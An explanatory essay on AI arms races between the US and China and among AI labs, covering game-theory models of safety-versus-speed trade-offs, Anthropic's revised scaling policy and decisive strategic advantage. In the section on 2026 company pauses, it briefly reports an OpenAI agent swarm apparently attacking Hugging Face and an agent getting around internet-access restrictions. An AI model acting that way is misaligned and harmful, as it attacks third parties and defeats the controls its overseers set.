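# Arms races in advanced AI and whether a dominant power can stabilise them

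## What is an arms race in advanced AI, and is one under way?

An arms race in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a competition in which states or companies build ever more capable systems because their rivals do the same, and none of them ends up safer. Most people use the phrase to mean the United States and China, though American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another just as hard. One side might win and dominate everybody else, the fear of losing might start a war, or a developer in a hurry might build something that nobody can control. Some writers conclude that the safest outcome is for one well-meaning power to win outright and then enforce the peace, while others think that is the outcome most worth avoiding. How urgent this disagreement is depends on whether anybody is actually racing, and toward what.

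### Terms

In the familiar Cold War arms race, the Soviet Union built missiles, the United States responded by building more of its own, and the Soviet Union responded in turn. By the 1980s the two governments held tens of thousands of warheads, and neither population was safer. The definition requires each side to build up its weapons because the other does. Two countries that both buy tanks, one to fight rebels and the other to guard a different border, are therefore not in an arms race with each other.

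Governments that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. Scholars of international relations use the term "security dilemma" for situations in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe and prompt them to respond. For example, a state might build a missile shield only to protect its cities, but a rival that relied on its missiles to deter an attack would then have to build more of them or find another weapon.

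Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most able humans. Narrow AI works in one domain, such as chess. An AGI could draft a lease, find a bug in payroll software and plan a clinical trial, all as well as a first-rate professional. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all such tasks. It might, for instance, design a weapon whose workings no human physicist could understand. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says it could be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since shifted to much earlier dates, and a few researchers believe AGI already exists.

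American official language has blurred the meaning of these terms since the autumn of 2026. On September 22, President Donald Trump suggested to the UN General Assembly that AI might be renamed "superintelligence", or SI, because "artificial" makes it sound unreal, according to Infostart's Hungarian news report *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). Trump therefore uses "SI" to mean AI in general, and a listener cannot conclude from the word alone that Washington is trying to build superintelligence as the academic literature defines it.

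A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and enforce the rules that other states live under, as Rome was in the first-century Mediterranean. Under a balance of power, no state can dominate because the others can check it. Nineteenth-century Europe worked roughly like this, because if Britain, France, Russia, Austria or Prussia tried to gain too much power, it could expect the others to combine against it. AI matters to both ideas because it might give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all its rivals combined. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first builder of superintelligence would get such a lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls one possible result a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent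 threats to its own supremacy.

### Companies, governments and armies

People use "the AI race" to refer to several contests with different competitors and different prizes. In a working paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, both limited only by money and physical constraints. Competition between armed forces works differently, so it helps to treat it as a third contest.

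The companies are the ones openly saying they want AGI, and they have the money to try to build it. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts US private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. Segal also quotes OpenAI researchers who thought it plausible, in February 2026, that private spending on advanced AI had passed the military research budgets of nearly every country. They work for one of the spenders, but the comparison is not far-fetched. If a company wins the race, its country does not necessarily win too. In the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while American forces were still using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran.

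It is less clear what the winner of a race between the American and Chinese governments would get. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military victory from economic victory, and describes the economic race as more like a scramble to secure oil than a programme to build nuclear weapons. David Sacks, who served as Trump's AI czar, had economic victory in mind when he said that winning means the world runs on American technology and not on China's. A country could win the economic race without anyone building a superintelligence.

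Armies, meanwhile, compete over narrow AI, such as software that sorts intelligence, steers drones or shortens the time between seeing a target and firing on it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the broadcaster VOA in November 2026 that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and so act faster than an adversary. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Speed in war is relative, so what one army gains the other loses. The label "arms race" therefore fits this contest fairly well, though the contest could go on for decades without involving AGI.

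People often mistake evidence of one of these contests for evidence of another. A Chinese general's desire for faster targeting software is only weak evidence about whether the Chinese government wants superintelligence, and OpenAI's rivalry with Google is no evidence either way.

### The case that Washington and Beijing are racing

US government documents openly describe AI development as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this recommendation alongside the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". The plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, as Lawfare notes. Trump's foreword calls for "unquestioned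 and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*).

Politicians from both main American parties describe AI as a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China" and President Biden, who insisted in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead. It also cites a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Transformer describes how, after ChatGPT appeared that November, officials came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever got there first would keep the lead for good. They hoped to stop China by limiting its access to chips.

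Trump was blunter still in autumn 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote a September message in which he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. On November 19, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen chaired by the Chinese president Xi Jinping, he called his country the world leader in superintelligence and said "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", though he also asked for care with the technology's "bad elements". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes the passage at length. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that four days before the meeting, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed a declaration on guarding sensitive technologies and supply chains.

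This evidence shows that American leaders want to be first and think of AI as something a country can win, but not that the government is trying to build superintelligence. The commission can only recommend a crash programme. Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. And his AI adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, which an official would be unlikely to say if the government were racing to build it.

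There is less evidence of racing on the Chinese side. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 contains a line about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". VOA reported that Chris McGuire, formerly of the US National Security Council, argued after the two presidents' September summit that China trails but is close enough to believe it can catch up. That would give Beijing a reason to race, but it doesn't show that Beijing is racing.

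### The case that they are not

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, has put the opposing view most sharply. In a 2026 book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He denies that Beijing is racing for a permanent lead in AI, although in a passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce he calls it plausible that a lead could one day become permanent.

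His case about China rests on what its government publishes and funds. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, which he wrote with the independent researcher Kristy Loke for The Wire China, reports that most of the influential policy advisers in Beijing doubt that AGI is imminent, and that there is no sign of a Manhattan-type project. The leadership wants AI in factories and offices, to help move the economy away from cheap exports. Transformer adds that the AI+ Initiative, the country's main blueprint, never mentions AGI, and that the state has made no concerted move to centralise compute (the chips and data centres that train AI systems), which a state-led push for AGI through scale would require. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide usefulness more than a machine smarter than its makers, so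 a Hangzhou executive who names it as his goal may not mean what Sam Altman of OpenAI means.

China's public diplomacy also suggests, though only weakly, that it is not racing. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and in Shenzhen in November he called for the two powers to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But a government that is behind has good reason to favour shared rules, and Xi has also offered developing countries a Chinese-backed alternative to Western AI systems. The speeches therefore fit a country that is losing a race about as well as one that is not racing.

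Some warnings about a race with China have come from companies that stood to gain from them. In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim published *When the chips are down*, a study of technology firms as power brokers in the US-China race, and the Transformer article draws on their research. Some of the episodes are hard to interpret charitably. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to match it; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would let China take the lead. In its submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including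 as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to sell exaggerated a foreign threat.

Advocates with a stake in the claim can still be right, and Transformer acknowledges that some are sincere. Their lobbying explains why policymakers in Washington hear so much about a race with China, but judging whether the race exists requires evidence about China.

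Washington's conduct is also hard to reconcile with a race to superintelligence. Under Trump, the government has allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell its H200 processors to China under licence. It had earlier annoyed national security experts by letting sales of the weaker H20 resume in the same season as the "Winning the Race" plan, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts. Rendall and colleagues infer that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. This argument makes sense only for someone competing over market share, because nobody who expected the first superintelligence to decide the fate of the world would sell a rival the chips to build it. Biden's officials, who did expect something like that, tried to cut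 off China's supply of chips.

The sceptics' case comes from fewer independent writers than the number of titles suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote several of the key pieces, and the "triple risk" paper shares two of its three authors with *Against racing to AGI*. Others reach similar conclusions independently. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions the idea of a finish line, and a writer for the Lowy Institute doubts that a contest without a clear end point counts as a race.

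The more serious caution is that Chinese labs may be holding back because they lack the means to race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so staking everything on scale would make little sense for them. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. If a shortage of chips is what keeps China out of the race, its restraint may not last, because H200 sales are easing that shortage.

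On balance, the strict definition of an arms race fits the American companies and the two armed forces much better than it fits the two governments' pursuit of superintelligence. The governments compete hard over technology in general, but they have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They would be in a race to superintelligence only if each were pursuing it because the other was. So far, the public evidence shows Washington talking about winning, while Beijing talks mostly about manufacturing. Confidence about Beijing's intentions should stay modest, since a secret programme would leave little trace in published plans.

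### How belief in a race can start one

A false belief that a race is under way could still help start one. Suppose officials in Washington wrongly believe that China is racing to build superintelligence. They loosen safety rules at home, tighten chip controls and announce that they intend to dominate. Officials in Beijing, who had been thinking about productivity and an ageing workforce, now face a stronger rival that has declared this aim. They pour money into the most advanced systems and look for other ways to put pressure on the United States. Officials in Washington take this response as proof that they were right, although China joined the race only because of their honest mistake.

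Parts of the sequence are already visible. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and China's responses as a snowball effect, and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant there said the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. That is only one remark, but it shows how the loop would work, with each side's actions weakening the people on the other side who argue for restraint.

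Hawks can reasonably reply that no government can stake its safety on its reading of another country's planning documents, and that if China did make a dash for superintelligence, an America that had relaxed would find out late. This is how the security dilemma looks to a government inside it. The disagreement is about whether China's choices depend on America's. American restraint would achieve nothing if China will pursue superintelligence as soon as it has the chips. But the cautious wording of China's Five-Year Plan suggests that it may be undecided, in which case a loud American campaign to win could push it into the race.

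It is hard to find evidence that would settle whether an AI arms race is under way. Cold War governments could at least roughly count each other's missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted this way, and that even its developers measure its capabilities badly. A Chinese government that was not racing would therefore struggle to prove it, and policymakers in Washington would see each strong new model from DeepSeek or Alibaba as another reason to speed up.

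## Why does competition push rivals toward the most powerful system they can build?

A government that cannot measure a rival's AI cannot tell how much AI it needs to keep itself safe. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer summarises offensive realism, a theory of great powers that starts from much the same problem. He assumes that no authority stands above states to rescue one in trouble, and that every state has some ability to attack others. He also assumes that no state can be certain what another intends, let alone what its leaders will intend in five or ten years, and that states put survival first and plan for it fairly rationally. Mearsheimer concludes that each great power will try to get the largest share of world power it can, and would ideally like to dominate the whole system.

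In this theory, states keep seeking more power because they can't know how much they need to be safe. A government might be strong enough today without knowing what its rival will be able to do in ten years. Mearsheimer, in a passage that Gowan quotes in *A Calculus of Power*, writes that "only a misguided state would pass up an opportunity to become hegemon" because it thought it already had enough power to survive.

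Maurizio Tinnirello applies the theory to AI in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*. In the chapter's opening, he cites Bostrom's "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Under Mearsheimer's assumptions, a government could sincerely endorse this principle and still build as fast as possible, because it couldn't know whether other governments were sincere.

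Mearsheimer thinks governments can at least judge each other's capabilities, but AI makes the problem worse because it is much harder to assess than tanks and ships. Better AI is also useful for nearly everything a state worries about, from codebreaking to factory output, so it is hard to say how much would be enough.

Other realists don't accept that fear drives states to seek hegemony. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* explains that defensive realists expect states to stop well short of it when geography or technology makes defending easier than attacking. If AI mostly helps defenders, for instance by finding flaws in software before an attacker does, a government could feel safe with a somewhat weaker system than its rival's. Slenzok, in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, objects to treating each state as a single actor. That assumption is a real weakness when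 the theory is applied to AI, because companies build the systems and have their own motives. The theory also doesn't easily explain why the US government approved chip sales to China.

Unlike a navy, a superintelligence might escape its owner's control, which gives a state that puts survival first a reason not to build one. Whether competition overrides that reason depends on the odds of losing control and on what each side stands to gain, so much of the argument has moved into game theory.

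### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

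A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader's advantage in capability is its lead. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − lead. The runner-up would then win, and its expected payoff would be about s − lead, the probability that its AI works. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the runner-up expects s × (1 − e). It is indifferent between the two when

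s − lead = s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s = lead ÷ e.

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, e, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. More caution would give the runner-up a reason to undercut it, and less would add risk without any benefit. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The runner-up could overtake it only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.5 raises the leader's safety to 0.4. The leader wins in all of these cases, and it takes these risks only so that the runner-up won't find it worth trying to overtake.

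The number of teams matters because the leader in a crowded field usually has a rival close behind. When capability ranges from 0 to 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The chances of disaster below come from the paper's formulas for that range.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
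|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The percentages are useful for showing the direction of the changes, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure enmity or µ in the real world. More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column. Outside the table's range, adding teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

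More surprisingly, the risk in every row is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. Teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to take greater risks to get ahead, while a team that doesn't know its position can only consider its average chance of winning. Intelligence agencies that discover how close a rival is could therefore make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

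### Does the model favour a dominant leader?

At first sight, the model supports the idea that a dominant power could stabilise an AI arms race. The danger disappears once the leader's advantage is as large as the enmity between the teams, and with only one team there would be no race. Someone who took the model literally might want one country to get so far ahead that nobody could threaten its position, because it could then be careful without losing its lead.

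Armstrong and colleagues also recommend reducing enmity, for example through joint projects or shared discoveries, which works just as well in their model as a larger lead. The model holds enmity fixed while the lead changes. Suppose a country doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4, and this alarms its rival so much that enmity rises from 0.5 to 1. Safety stays at 0.4 despite the larger lead. If enmity rose faster than the lead, safety would fall. This seems quite possible between states, since a country about to become helpless has more to fear than one slightly behind.

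The runner-up in the model can only cut corners or accept defeat. A real runner-up could also steal the leader's work, sabotage its data centres or go to war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state might well attack a rival that was close to a decisive advantage.

"Safety" also has a narrow meaning here, covering only the chance of disaster. When enmity and lead are both 1, the model gives no risk of disaster, yet the losers get a payoff of 0, the same as in a disaster. Concerns about what a dominant power would do with its victory are therefore reflected only in the losers' payoffs.

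This model also treats capability as a matter of luck, so it can't show how one team's investment provokes another's. It explains why competitors neglect safety once they are racing, but not why they seek a larger lead in the first place. That explanation has to come from something like Mearsheimer's theory, or from commerce.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents accidents,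 misuse and conflict between great powers.

If its rival stays at baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B), where A is the value of winning and B is the value of losing, but it also loses c. If the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, so c doesn't affect its decision and it accelerates too.

A country therefore gains by accelerating against a cautious rival only if (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is larger than c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left side equals 2. If c is 1, a country gets 7 by accelerating alone, 6 if both stay at baseline, 5 if both accelerate and 3 if only its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both end up with 5 when they could have had 6 by staying at baseline.

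If c is 3, accelerating alone brings 5, less than the 6 from mutual caution, so a country now prefers to be cautious as long as its rival is. But if the rival accelerates, the country still prefers accelerating, which brings 3, to being left behind with 1. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are therefore both stable, and the countries might get stuck in the second, which is much worse for both. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

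Katzke and Futerman believe that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They value holding back together so highly because they think a race could lead to war, loss of control or the end of liberal democracy in the winning country.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a government gains by cheating even when it is certain that its rival will hold back, so an agreement needs penalties. In a trust dilemma, good evidence that the rival is holding back is enough to sustain an agreement.

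RAND's report and *The Manhattan Trap* disagree less than their titles suggest. Abraham and colleagues allow for both games, and which one applies depends on how large the dangers are compared with the prize. Katzke and Futerman also accept that a frightened state might race despite the dangers. In their example, Washington is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, which it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk. If it could somehow become confident that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%, it would stop for the same reason.

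*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, calculates how likely losing control of superintelligence must be before a side would rather hold back than build it alone. In its model, both sides get 0 if nobody builds. A side that builds alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't, so it prefers to hold back when the probability of losing control is greater than W ÷ (W + D). This threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

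That formula leaves out how bad losing would be, because a side can't lose to a rival that has paused. But the harm from losing does affect how confident each side must be that the other will pause. Suppose the chance of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. On the post's payoffs, if losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% sure. Politicians who describe a rival's victory as the end of freedom therefore make restraint harder, even where it would be worthwhile.

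A commenter on the post objected that leaders may stand to gain or lose different things than their countries do. A leader might see fast progress to superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, and so accept a risk that would be foolish for everyone else.

AGI is unlikely to come from one decision, so Abraham and colleagues also model the two countries choosing repeatedly until one of them builds it. Each round without AGI brings an interim return, such as income from existing AI systems. In the example with c at 1, a country gains 1 by cheating if AGI arrives that round. If there is a 90% chance that AGI won't arrive, mutual caution has to return only about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone to offset the incentive to cheat. If that chance is 50%, it has to return 1 more. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI seems to get closer.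 For companies, the interim returns probably favour speed anyway, since a firm that releases a better model sooner takes customers from one that waits.

When rivals face the same choice repeatedly, each can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, which can keep both cautious. The threat is worthless if nobody can detect the cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends RAND's work to risks that accumulate over time and concludes that such risks could create conditions for cooperation.

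### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Armstrong and colleagues allow a rival's victory to be as bad as a disaster, but don't let disaster be any worse than that. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this restriction. They model two states, and four variables decide what each does:

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
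- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. A cost of 1 is as bad as a safe win is good, and C can be much higher.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is meant to capture doubt about whether and how anybody can build superintelligence. In the equations it determines how reliably a lead turns into victory.

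Roussel and colleagues assume that each state either pauses, which makes its own development slower but completely safe, or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win eventually. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51.4% put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10% or more, although median forecasts for extinction itself are often around 5%. The 15% is a judgement that affects the results.

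The model produces four "worlds". The ranges in the table follow from the paper's equations when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1.

| World | What the two states do | Cost of losing control (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below about 1.6, with no lead |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | About 1.6 to 8.9, with no lead |
| Safe Harmony | Each pauses whatever the other does | Above about 8.9, with no lead |
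| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | About 1.4 to 3.6, with a lead of 0.2 |

If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, evenly matched states would need a C of about 2.9, not 1.6, for a mutual pause to be stable. Reducing the prize, W, to 0.7 lowers the threshold from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 has about the same effect, because a state that isn't sure it can win a sprint has less reason to start one.

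When C is 2.5, two evenly matched states are in the Trust world, where they either both pause, with no risk of catastrophe, or both race, with a 15% risk. If one has a lead of 0.2, it pauses, but the laggard races and has a 38% chance of winning. The overall risk is then about 6%, which is lower than if both raced but higher than if both paused. With a lead of 0.5, the laggard almost never wins, and the risk falls below half a percent. A very large lead therefore makes the world safer in this model, provided that the size of the lead doesn't change what the laggard stands to lose and that the laggard can't attack the leader. The possibility of such subversion complicates the case for a dominant leader.

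Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves a lot out. Its states choose only once, and the race ends when somebody builds superintelligence, although in reality the loser might carry on and build an uncontrolled system of its own. Both states also face the same known cost, while real governments may disagree about it. The model treats each government as a single player, but an American president has an election to think about and may prefer a decision that looks strong this year to one that protects the country in twenty years.

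Their claim that a moratorium is becoming more likely is weaker than the model. It rests on growing worry about AI, as open letters, opinion polls and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024 suggest. That evidence doesn't show how large Xi or Trump thinks C is, and Trump's speech in Shenzhen gave little sign that he thinks it is 9. They themselves say that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

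### What companies did in 2026

Companies face the same choices on a smaller scale, and their conduct in 2026 offers a rough test. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, in the original version, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that promise.

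Anthropic gave competition as one reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators intervened. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which the July 8 revision kept.

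Roussel and colleagues' equations show why pausing alone might look pointless. If two evenly matched players race, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses alone, the risk falls only to about 12%, while that player's chance of winning drops from 50% to 18%.

However, Anthropic's decision doesn't show which game the companies are in, because racing is the best reply to a racing rival in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. Telling the two apart would require seeing what Anthropic does when its competitors hold back. The company also had a commercial interest in dropping the pledge, so its stated reasons deserve some caution.

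Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change and says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. A commenter on his post replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to him as an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the episode as a matter of trust and asks how far the company broke its promises. If the companies are in a trust dilemma, this is a serious problem, because escaping one depends on competitors believing one another's promises, and they have now seen a promise abandoned under competitive pressure.

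Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless slowed some of their work that summer. In July OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until August 28. Anthropic reported on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI did so after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

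These pauses wouldn't be expected in a simple prisoner's dilemma. One explanation is that the consequences weren't shared in the way RAND's model assumes. A company whose agents break into another company has to deal with investigators and nervous customers itself, which gives it a reason to slow down regardless of what its competitors do. The summer pauses were also short and partial. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on September 3, less than a week after it lifted the hold on its training run.

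The companies were also responding to accidents they had survived, whereas in the models disaster strikes once, at the end, without warning. How far the companies' example applies to governments depends partly on whether governments would hear about such accidents. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack within days, but a military laboratory could keep a similar failure secret, and its rival would have no new reason to slow down.

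## Would the leader gain a decisive advantage?

Every model of an AI race includes a prize for winning, and the largest prize would be a decisive strategic advantage over all rivals combined. Bostrom, quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, counts an advantage as decisive if it is enough for "complete world domination". Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that using a decisive advantage can still bring serious losses. An American president might be certain of defeating China and still not attack, because one surviving Chinese missile could destroy Los Angeles.

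If no such advantage is possible, coming second is much less frightening, because the losers could resist the winner together while they caught up.

### How a small lead could grow

The usual argument for a decisive advantage starts with AI taking over AI research. People now think of a change to a model, write the code, run an experiment and interpret the result. Once AI can do all of this, a lab can run thousands of copies day and night. The copies build a better AI, which then does the research even faster. Writers on AI call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

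The first lab to start the loop pulls away from its rivals. Its government could then use the AI to break into rivals' computers and disrupt their AI projects. It could also automate much of its economy and use the extra output to build far more weapons than anyone else, perhaps including kinds nobody has thought of yet. Delaney, who sets out roughly this sequence, thinks the explosion could go very far, because chip production and algorithms could still improve by many factors of ten.

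The leader's advantage in capability grows if progress speeds up, but not if progress is merely fast. Suppose a Chinese lab is four months behind an American one, and capability doubles every four months at both. The American lab's AI is twice as capable today and will still be twice as capable in five years. But suppose that once AI reaches a certain level, it can do the research itself, and capability then doubles every two weeks. The American lab reaches this level first and has time for almost nine doublings before the Chinese lab gets there. By then the American AI is about 400 times as capable as the Chinese one, although the Chinese lab is still only four months behind.

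The same calculation for other lags gives these results:

| Rival's lag | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every four months | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| Four months | 2 times | About 400 times |
| Seven months | 3.4 times | About 38,000 times |

These numbers are only a rough guide to the leader's advantage, because capability has no agreed unit. A lab with 400 times as much research labour wouldn't make 400 times as many discoveries if its experiments had to wait for chips.

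The lead might also be brief. The Chinese lab starts its own explosion when it reaches the same level, so if progress levels off for any reason, the Chinese lab reaches the plateau four months after the American one. The American government would have roughly that long to do something lasting with its advantage, such as crippling the Chinese project.

### Rivals one step behind

The leader's rivals would have AI of their own, so the leader might not gain a decisive advantage even if its superintelligence could defeat today's armies. *Against racing to AGI* numbers the successive levels of AI capability and argues that there may be no single level at which AI can dominate everyone with weaker AI. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Similarly, a modern frigate could sink the whole fleet at Trafalgar, but having the newest frigates doesn't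 give a country control of the sea.

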